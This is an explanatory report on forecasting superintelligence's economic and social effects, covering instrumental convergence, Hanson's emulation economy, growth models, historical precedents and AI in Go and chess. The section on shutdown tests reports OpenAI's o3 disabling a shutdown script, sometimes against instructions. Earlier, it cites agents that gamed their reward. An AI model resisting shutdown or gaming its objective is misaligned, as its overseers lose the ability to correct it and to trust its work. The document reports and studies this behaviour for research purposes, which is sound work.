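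Gallow regards the preservation of desires as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. The two positions are partly compatible, since Gallow's Sia judges the change beforehand by the desires she still has, and she may expect to dislike the result whether or not changing would be irrational.

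### A tendency, and some tests

Instrumental convergence implies that a system has a reason to seek power if it pursues a goal beyond its current task, if more power would help with acceptable downsides, and if nothing else it values outweighs the gain. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given system meets these conditions. The argument doesn't predict how a particular system will behave. The theorem establishes a tendency among reward functions, and nobody knows how well that corresponds to a tendency among real machines.

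Some experiments show that systems can learn the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, that learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. He considers these agents too simple for us to learn much from them about more capable ones. As a contrast, he told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understood the problem, but only weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real laboratories and a deadline.

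Shutdown tests provide more direct evidence. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the script, in a few cases even after being told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test but told o3 that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and it complied. So o3 may have been following its first instruction, to finish the problems, without any general drive to survive. Instrumental convergence could still be at work, because a system has to stay on to finish a task. But a few words of instruction changed the result, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive common to nearly all agents.

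### From an agent to a society

Suppose the strongest version of the argument is correct and every superintelligence will seek resources. A forecaster could then predict that a company's system would try to obtain more electricity and computers, but not whether it would buy them, steal them or persuade a government to provide them, or whether its rivals would stop it. Gallow notes that if power means the ability to achieve one's own goals, one agent's gain need not be anyone else's loss. A system that built its own power stations might make electricity cheaper for everyone, while one that bought up the existing supply would raise the price.

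The same agent could also have opposite effects in two countries. In one, the public owns the agent and every household receives a share of its earnings, while in the other, ten families own it. Income is distributed differently even though the physical limits and the agent's goals and abilities are the same. Forecasting that distribution requires knowing who owns the machines, what they cost to run, and which jobs people still do.

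## Can economics describe a society in which minds can be copied?

Economists routinely study who owns the machines, what they cost to run and which jobs people keep. But economic theory usually assumes that a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. If an employer could copy a skilled worker in an afternoon, some parts of the theory would lead to startling conclusions and others would no longer apply.

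### A forecast from standard theory

The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest attempt to work out those answers, in *The Age of Em* (2016). He describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems". To make one, engineers would scan a person's brain and build a computer model whose parts respond to signals as that person's brain cells do. The em would think, talk and work much like the original, but its owner could copy it, pause it or run it a thousand times faster.

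Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and applies accepted findings from physics, economics and sociology to many areas of their lives, fitting the results into a single consistent scenario. For example, he cites research finding that people's mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. He infers that ems would spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks and that many of their tasks would last about an hour. When he has to choose between assumptions, he picks the most likely or the simplest, so he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

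Hanson makes modest claims for the method. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. Hanson also argues that long-range social forecasts have succeeded before, citing the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 predicted what life would be like a century later. Alexander checked Watkins's 28 predictions, which included strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q, and judged only eight even somewhat correct.

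Besides cheap scanning, Hanson assumes that engineers can make only small adjustments to an emulated mind, because they still don't understand how brains work, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. The second assumption already looks wrong, because AI models outperform people at many tasks and nobody has emulated a human brain. We may therefore never be able to test most of Hanson's forecast, but his argument about wages requires much less than the full scenario.

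### How copying lowers wages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good programmer earns $100,000 a year and that an em programmer costs $5,000 a year in hardware and electricity.

1. A company scans one excellent programmer and fills a thousand posts with copies of her.
2. Each copy brings in far more than it costs, so the company and its rivals make more copies.
3. The copies compete for the same jobs, and the wage falls.
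4. Copying stops being profitable when the wage gets close to $5,000.

The process depends on competition. If only one programmer had agreed to a scan, whoever controlled her copies could limit their number and keep the wage high. Hanson estimates that competition would be strong enough once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Almost all wages would then be within about a factor of four of running costs, or at most about $20,000 in this example. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth keeps workers near subsistence. Most people lived on wages like these before the industrial era, but an em population might grow in weeks rather than the decades a human population takes.

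Biological humans could not compete at such wages, so Hanson expects them to live on their investments. Their wealth would grow quickly but become a smaller share of the world's total. People who owned shares or land could become very rich, but those with only their labour to sell would depend on other people's support. Governments could prevent this by restricting copying, although Hanson thinks they would need close worldwide coordination and a lot of surveillance.

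### Which people would employers copy?

Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, accepted the technology for the sake of argument but rejected most of the forecast. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he points out that Hanson reasons from how people behave now, although employers would copy only a tiny, selected sample of them. Caplan expects employers to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. On Econlib (2016), he wrote that economists cannot begin to apply standard theory without knowing which people employers would copy, and that at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong if employers copy docile people and treat them as slaves.

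Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, after which Caplan lowered his estimate to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 19 claims on those pages that Caplan had clearly judged, of which Caplan disputed 12, or 63%. Six of the 12 disputes came from the assumption that ems would be robot-like. Caplan and Hanson would thus agree on much of the economics if they agreed on what ems would be like.

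Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that today's most productive people are the best evidence about what would motivate ems. He says fear of pain doesn't motivate these people, and that research finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. Caplan answered on Bet On It that this research covers workers who are free to resign. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not resign, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of execution. Neither economist has evidence about workers whom an employer can delete and restore from a backup. The problem resembles the Lucas critique, since findings about motivation may depend on a right to resign that ems would not have.

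Caplan also doubts that human investors would keep their wealth for long. Ems would live through millennia in one calendar year, so a small risk in each em generation would add up. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk over 100 generations would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Hanson considers a thousand times human speed typical. At that speed, with 25 years to a generation, a calendar year would contain only 40 generations and the risk would be about 18%. Caplan made up the 0.5% figure, but he is right that institutions which look stable over human lifetimes could fail within months. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that investors would keep their wealth, based on ems relying on the same laws to protect their own property.

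Alexander has the opposite worry, that the workers would not stay human. Employers could give ems the equivalent of stimulants without the bodily side effects, suppress their interest in sex or control the reward centres of their brains. He expects competition to favour such changes until ems no longer fall in love or daydream. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that ordinary minds are useful because workers who take breaks get more done, wandering thoughts turn up hidden problems, and friendships help people cooperate. This is a reasonable guess about the first ems, which engineers would barely know how to alter, but it is less convincing for later ones, because engineers could test each change on thousands of copies.

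### If the minds are not human

Alexander thinks that AI of a quite different design will come before ems, just as engineers built aeroplanes without copying the muscles of birds. If so, the hour-long tasks and the breaks would no longer apply, nor would most of what Hanson says about romance, religion and politics, because he derived them from human psychology. His conclusions about signals and speed are more likely to apply. He calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of one another to talk without a noticeable delay. Any other minds that had to respond to each other that fast would face a similar limit.

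The wage argument also holds if AI systems can do a job, copying them is cheap and their suppliers compete. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for better software as well as more and better chips, is growing about tenfold each year. After ten years at that rate, developers could replace each AI system they run today with more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues also cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. Hanson's reasoning implies this kind of price fall, although the estimates concern test scores rather than whole jobs.

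Competition is the least certain of the three conditions. A few companies might control the best systems and charge nearly as much as the human workers they replace. Wages would still come under pressure, but the companies would keep most of the savings instead of passing them on to customers.

The kind of mind also affects who receives the income. Hanson predicts that wages would make up a larger share of world income, because he counts the earnings of ems as wages and there would be many ems. An AI system that belongs to a company earns no wage, so income from the same work would count as capital income. Two economists could therefore agree about what machines do and how much they produce, yet make opposite forecasts about labour's share of income. Ems would also rent hardware and buy entertainment, whereas other AI systems might buy nothing for themselves, so demand would depend on what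 their owners, and the governments that tax them, chose to buy.

### Growth when machines do the work

Hanson estimates that an em economy would double in size about every month. He bases this partly on factories, which can already produce machinery worth as much as their own in one to three months, and partly on past growth rates. By his figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 at the first transition and about 67 at the second, and another drop of similar size would bring it to between three weeks and three months.

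Caplan puts the chance of the economy doubling every month at less than one in a million, even if ems arrive. He expects shortages of land and materials and delays from zoning rules, and he thinks each increase in the growth rate would expose new obstacles. Hanson replies that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Two past jumps in growth are very little evidence for Hanson's estimate, but they are also a reason to doubt that anyone can justify a probability as low as Caplan's.

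Growth models make the disagreement easier to state. If machines can do every job, including building more machines, the economy no longer has to wait for the human population to grow. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and the growth rate is:

growth rate = *s* × *a* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *a* is what a machine produces in a year as a multiple of its own value, and *d* is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. To double every month, an economy that reinvested everything would need *a* to be above 8. The buildings and equipment of a rich country today, together with their workers, produce roughly a third of their value in a year. Hanson's argument therefore requires *a* to rise about 25-fold, and Caplan has to explain why it could not.

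In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether cheap computing was already pushing the economy towards a "singularity" of ever faster growth. He argued that if computers can replace other inputs easily enough, capital takes a rising share of income and growth keeps accelerating. He looked for signs of this in American data, such as accelerating productivity and a rapid rise in capital's share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Such tests could detect an acceleration that had already begun, but they are little help in forecasting the effects of an invention that doesn't exist yet.

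Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) divided production into many tasks and supposed that machines took over more of them each year. When the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the tasks people still do limit total output. Farming, for example, became so productive that food now takes up a small part of spending in rich countries, and further improvements in farming add little to total output. In the same framework, however, automating every task removes that limit, and automating research can make growth accelerate.

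Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) studied how wages might change as machines take over more work. In their model, machines can do increasingly complex tasks as computing improves. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines but not for people, and automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if firms automate jobs faster than they build the equipment that would make the remaining workers productive.

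Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumed that computers could do all economically valuable work. In his model, a person's wage eventually settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Hanson's result is similar, but Restrepo's model doesn't require emulated brains. Growth comes from adding computers, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, although people might still do some work that growth does not depend on. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) based their forecast on past American automation. They found that growth would speed up over the next 75 years, but slowly, because output would still depend on tasks that people do. Much of the difference between these forecasts comes from what the economists assume about the last tasks left to people.

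### One parameter, very different futures

A small example shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Let *Y* be output, *A* the amount of AI work and *H* the amount of human work, with equal weights:

*Y* = (½*A*^*r* + ½*H*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms use about σ% more of it relative to human work. Human work stays at 1, and *A* also starts at 1, so output starts at 1.

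Suppose *A* rises to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 2*A*/(*A* + 1). Output rises to 200/101, or about 1.98, and stays below 2 however large *A* becomes. This would fit a drug company whose AI designs medicines a hundred times faster while people still have to run every trial. With an elasticity of 2, *r* is ½ and output rises to (½ × 10 + ½)² = 30.25. AI work can then replace much of the human work instead of being limited by it.

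The table adds some other values. It assumes that competition sets the pay for each kind of work at what one more unit of that work would add to output. Human pay starts at 0.5.

| Elasticity | Output when *A* = 100 | Upper limit on output | Human share of income | Human pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | almost 100% | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 99% | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 | 63% | 4.7 |
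| 1 | 10 | none | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 30.25 | none | 9% | 2.75 |

Human pay rises in every row, even when the human share of income falls to 9%. Human workers do worse in Hanson's scenario because ems can do everything that people can. If AI were a perfect substitute for people in this example, output would reach 50.5 and human pay would stay at 0.5. If both kinds of worker also needed land or electricity in fixed supply, pay would fall, because each additional AI worker would leave less for the others.

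Economists have often estimated a related elasticity, that between capital and labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and weaknesses in method. Some well-known studies find values above 1. In the example, output rises by about a third if the elasticity is 0.3, but becomes more than seven times as high if it is 0.9.

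Better statistics on today's economy would not settle the matter. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between people and machines come from machines that mostly need people to operate them, and from changes far smaller than a hundredfold increase. Even the effects of AI on employment measured so far come from systems that can't do most jobs alone. The elasticity may also change as AI takes over more tasks. A superintelligence would by definition exceed people at nearly all tasks, so human work would limit output only where customers or the law required a person, as they might for judges or priests. The next limit might be electricity or the length of a drug trial, and the elasticity doesn't measure either.

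### What economists expect

Economists have to use judgement where the models leave the answer open. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey co-written by Philip Tetlock, compares the views of academic economists with those of AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, about 560 people responded between October 2025 and February 2026.

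The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The groups' agreement only weakly supports the 2.5% figure, since forecasters can share the same mistake, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did.

The survey also asked what would happen if AI advanced much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name reports that economists gave this "rapid" scenario a 14% chance and a moderate one 47%. In the moderate scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories. In the rapid one, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. He gives the economists' forecasts for that case, and Blockchain.News' *Economists Forecast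 Modest 2030–2050 GDP Gains Despite Rapid AI Progress* (2026) gives their forecasts without any condition:

| Economists' forecasts for the US | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, no condition | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, rapid AI progress | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, no condition | 62.6% | 61% | 58% |
| Labour force participation, rapid AI progress | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |

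Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It falls in both cases, and the decline respondents expected by 2030 is about what an ageing population would produce anyway. In the rapid scenario, it falls by a further three percentage points in 2050, or roughly eight million people, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of about 2.76 million per point. Economists expected job retraining to raise participation by one point and growth by 0.2 points. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71%.

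These are large social changes, but the acceleration is very small compared with those in the growth models. An economy growing at 3.5% a year takes about 20 years to double, compared with one month in Hanson's forecast. Wladawsky-Berger calculates that an economy growing at 3.5% would be about 25% larger in 2050 than one growing at 2.5%, a smaller gain than in any row of the worked example. The economists seem to expect strong bottlenecks or slow adoption, even when told to assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks. They could be judging soundly how firms and governments behave, or they may have stayed close to familiar growth rates, as many forecasters did at the start of the pandemic.

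Researchers can score the unconditional forecasts for 2030 once the official figures appear. They can score the forecasts that assume rapid progress only if that scenario occurs, and the economists gave it about a one-in-seven chance.

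## What can historical precedents and narrow superhuman systems show?

Some economists expect growth of only 3.5% even if AI surpasses people at most tasks, perhaps because earlier technologies took decades to change the economy. Other writers compare the arrival of superintelligence to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, or to the rise of humans over other animals, and expect something far worse. Researchers have also measured some of the effects of AI systems that already exceed people in a single field. All these cases differ from superintelligence, so a forecaster needs a reason to think their lessons apply to it.

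### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel described the difficulty in a 2008 book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Trott outlines Steel's running example in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Moulds on crops such as peanuts produce poisons called aflatoxins. Researchers can't feed these to people to test whether they cause cancer, so they use animals. But aflatoxin gives rats liver cancer and hardly affects mice, so toxicologists have to know whether people respond more like rats or mice. If they already knew what aflatoxin does to people, they wouldn't need the animals. Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle.

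According to Reiss (2017), the circle arises when the known case differs from the unknown one in a feature that causes the effect, and the unknown case is harder to study. For example, whether printing money raises prices may depend on a country's banking system, so a result from one country may not hold in another with a different system. Superintelligence meets both conditions, because it would differ from every precedent in the ability that is supposed to produce its effects, and nobody can study it yet.

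Steel tried to avoid this circle by breaking the process into steps and comparing only those where the two cases are likely to differ. Toxicologists can study how human liver cells process aflatoxin without exposing anyone to it, and such comparisons suggested that the rat was the better guide to humans. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that this would help much in economics. He also argues that recent statistical methods for applying an experiment's result to a new population don't avoid the circle, because they require enough information about that population to estimate the effect there directly. In a separate paper, he distinguishes this kind of extrapolation from extending a trend beyond the data. Forecasts about superintelligence usually need both, because they depend on AI continuing to improve and on the lesson of some earlier case applying to the resulting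 systems.

This circularity is less of an obstacle to forecasting how society would respond. Superintelligence doesn't exist, but researchers can already study how courts, hospitals and voters respond to other new technology. That evidence is useful for as long as those institutions stay roughly as they are.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for forecasting AI from earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and they base a policy of resilience on that expectation.

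Their argument concerns diffusion, the process by which an invention comes into general use. Narayanan, in a slide version of *AI as Normal Technology*, divides it into four stages:

- Researchers invent a method, such as large language models.
- Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- Early users adopt the products, for instance to create simple apps.
- People and organisations adapt, which might eventually mean software tailored to each user.

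Faster progress at the first stage doesn't necessarily speed up the others. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, because a model's test score doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. For example, a legal research tool might cite the right case 95% of the time, but a lawyer who has to check every citation would save little work.

Electricity is the standard example of slow adaptation. The economic historian Paul David explained that many factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove all the machines. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

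A superintelligence would also need power, equipment, customers and legal permission. Unlike electricity, though, it could presumably redesign a factory itself. Steel's approach suggests asking which steps were slow because people had to work out what to do. A superintelligence might shorten those to days. Other steps are slow because a regulator wants two years of safety data or because customers need time to trust a product, and these might take as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is strongest where this second kind of step limits the speed of change, as in medicine, and weakest where a company can change its own software overnight.

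*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that they move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal". It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first. Early figures can't show whether AI is normal, because a fast process can look slow for years. If AI added 0.1% to output this year and the effect doubled annually, it would add 1.6% after four years, which is easy to mistake for slow diffusion, and 51% after nine.

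### Conquests, other species and large organisations

Contact between unequal societies is a precedent in which the stronger side has aims of its own. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Spanish weapons contributed, but so did tens of thousands of warriors from peoples hostile to the Aztecs, and smallpox, which killed much of the capital's population. Japan, by contrast, changed its government and copied foreign industry after American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded access to its ports, and half a century later it defeated Russia in a war. A forecaster who knew only the technological gap between the two sides would have predicted either outcome badly.

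A superintelligence with its own aims might exploit divisions among people, as Cortés did when he conquered the Aztecs. But people build and train AI systems and supply their electricity, whereas the Aztecs had no such role in creating or sustaining the Spanish. The precedent is also easy to misuse, because people remember conquests better than encounters that ended in trade or a stalemate.

The relation between humans and other species is the only precedent in which one side lacked the other's concepts as well as its tools. The results have also been very mixed. Chickens outnumber people by roughly three to one and dogs are kept as pets, but gorillas, which are far more intelligent than chickens, are in danger of extinction. Each animal's fate depended much more on what people wanted from it, or from the land it lived on, than on how far its intelligence fell short of ours. This suggests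 that a superintelligence's goals matter more than the exact size of its lead. Gorillas also could not influence human goals or test early humans before they spread, whereas developers can, imperfectly, shape an AI's goals and test it before release.

Firms and states are a more reassuring comparison. No employee of an aircraft manufacturer could build an airliner alone, and probably none understands the whole company. In a 2023 *Economist* article, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any person can. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they criticise writers who treat AGI as a magical force that will dissolve existing institutions. Large organisations can also be fairly predictable. An economist can expect an airline to raise fares when fuel becomes more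 expensive without knowing how it plans its routes.

But organisations consist of people, who sleep, resign, talk to journalists and have mostly familiar motives. Even the most capable organisation would by definition be far less capable than a superintelligence. Organisations have not always stayed under control, either. The East India Company received a charter to trade in 1600, and it came to rule much of India with its own army before the British government took over in 1858.

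### How the choice of class sets the forecast

Forecasters could use all of these precedents by giving each a weight. If *w* is the weight of a reference class and *p* is the frequency of some outcome within it, the forecast is:

P = Σ *w* × *p*

The table applies this to the chance that people lose control of most major public decisions within fifty years of superintelligence. All the numbers are invented.

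| Reference class | Chance within the class | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Firms and states | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Contact between unequal societies | 50% | 4% | 30% |
| Humans and other species | 95% | 1% | 30% |
| **Forecast** | | **5%** | **46%** |

Anna and Ben agree about history. If historians showed that the weaker society lost control in only 30% of unequal contacts, rather than 50%, Anna's forecast would fall by less than one percentage point and Ben's by six, leaving them about 35 points apart. Most of their disagreement comes from their weights, which reflect how closely each thinks superintelligence would resemble each precedent. To justify those weights, they would have to know what superintelligence is like, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

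The best weights also depend on the question. Anna's seem sensible for forecasting when hospitals will let AI prescribe drugs, because doctors, insurers and regulators will decide that, much as they have for other technologies. Her weights are harder to defend for a system that pursues its own aims against opposition, because precedents such as the electric motor had no aims of their own.

### Go players after AlphaGo

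AI systems that are superhuman in one field avoid part of this problem because researchers can observe their effects. Go is the clearest case. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and other developers released superhuman programs in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 to study what happened to professional play.

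The researchers used the program KataGo to estimate a Go player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the program's best move. They scored each move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 47% chance when the best move gave 50% scored 97. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years, which surprised the researchers, and then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the moves that first departed from known sequences were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, so the gap shrank to about 0.09.

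Professionals did more than memorise the computer's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. The study can't prove that AI caused the change, because it has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. KataGo also learned by playing itself, as AlphaGo's successors did, so its scores may partly reflect how closely a player's moves resemble their style. But the timing makes AI by far the most likely cause.

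A forecaster who extended the flat trend in 2015 would have missed this improvement. One who reasoned that professionals study whatever wins might have predicted it, but the improvement was far from certain, since Shin and colleagues cite research in which experts stuck with familiar methods when better ones were available. Individual reactions were even harder to predict. Lee said after his defeat that he had to study Go more, and three years later he retired, saying that AI could not be beaten.

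Go also differs from most work because its professional tournaments are for people, so players could learn from the programs without having to compete with them. An accounting firm has no such rule, and might replace its accountants with AI instead of waiting for them to improve.

People could still beat the programs in some situations. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and several colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo. Its strategy won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and a strong amateur later learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. Inferring from KataGo's record against professionals that no human could beat it would have been a mistake.

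### Could grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether it had ideas that people lacked but could learn:

1. They searched the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns associated with particular plans.
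2. They kept the patterns that helped another AI system learn the same plans.
3. They removed patterns that human games could also account for.
4. They turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

After studying AlphaZero's solutions to some of the puzzles, the grandmasters found its moves more often than before. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

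This is encouraging evidence that an opaque system's knowledge need not be beyond human understanding. But the experiment was a before-and-after comparison of only four people, and its second step had already removed ideas that were hard to teach. So it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, or settle the dispute between Deutsch and McGinn about whether there are concepts people can never understand. It also came six years after AlphaZero learned chess, which would be too late for most forecasts.

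Sources disagree about how much AlphaZero changed human chess. *Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that professionals altered their style after seeing its games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, thought that people still played at much the same strength and in much the same style. Chess had no sudden jump like the one in Go, perhaps because its professionals had already been training with very strong programs for years. So even a forecast from one board game to another must account for what the players already knew.

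### A grandmaster against a queenless engine

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used chess to argue that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. They put AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and used grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. On these figures, AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably beat it. Under the Elo formula, the grandmaster's expected score would be about 99.7%.

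This view was reasonable at the time. Joshi (2025) reports in *Search-contempt* that before 2023 even the best chess programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2,000 at "odds", where the program starts without one of its pieces. Developers then adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, for odds games.

An ordinary chess program looks for the opponent's best replies. When it is a queen down, a deep search shows that every move loses against those replies, so it gives little guidance about which moves a person would find difficult. Joshi's method searches the opponent's replies only briefly, then assigns each one, including mistakes, a fixed probability. It uses the rest of the search to look for ways to exploit those replies. In a test at queen odds against a fixed opponent, Joshi raised the search from 800 positions per move to 20,000. The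 ordinary method's win rate fell from 35% to 25%, while the new method's rose from 58% to 82%.

Kaufman now runs the odds-playing versions of Leela on his home computers. He posted the result against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest in Restrepo's forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. He posted the results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The other results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

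| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Ehlvest | 3 minutes | Won 3–1 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Very fast ("bullet") | Drew the match |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Fast ("blitz") | Won 14–2 |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
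| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's claim has failed in fast games. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that a person needs to be almost an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even at queen odds in blitz. If that means a rating of 2,400, a grandmaster rated 2,500 would score about 64% on average, far short of reliably crushing the program. Leela still loses some games quickly. Kaufman explained earlier in the same thread that to win without a queen, it has to play as if its opponent will reply fairly weakly, which probably accounts for its occasional blunders.

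The claim may still be right for slow games. After the Jerusalem event, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that an international master rated about 2,400 would be an even match for the program at rook odds. If a rook counts as five pawns, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method gives a similar figure, 3,500 − 5 × 200 = 2,500. The project gives no estimate for slow games at queen odds, where a grandmaster would have a much better chance than in blitz. It calculates that at rook odds the program performs about 600 rating points better in blitz than in slow games.

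*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that online records overstate the program's strength, since people who start winning often stop or choose a smaller advantage. This bias doesn't apply to the games in Jerusalem, where players competed for prize money in a fixed number of games. They still had to play extremely well to win. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97%, while some players with scores of 90% to 92% lost.

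The material handicap has not changed since 2023, but developers have since trained programs for it and designed a search that allows for human mistakes. Estimates of what a superintelligence could do with little money or equipment could likewise be too low if they rest on systems that nobody designed to work under those limits. The games also show that people can offset some of a program's advantage if they have time to think. Outside chess, however, no rule guarantees them that time, and a rival company or country may not wait.

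### Trading programs and the flash crash

Chess and Go programs play one opponent under fixed rules, while financial markets offer evidence about what happens when many programs react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next twenty. Some shares briefly traded for a cent.

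In a joint account that September, the two American market regulators reported that an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If volume doubled from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, for example, the program's target rose from 900 to 1,800, even though there were no more long-term buyers. The price stopped falling after the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

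Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's program contributed to the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day. But the crash did not require a superintelligent system. An engineer could have explained the fund's selling rule in a sentence, yet the regulators took almost five months to reconstruct events that lasted less than half an hour.

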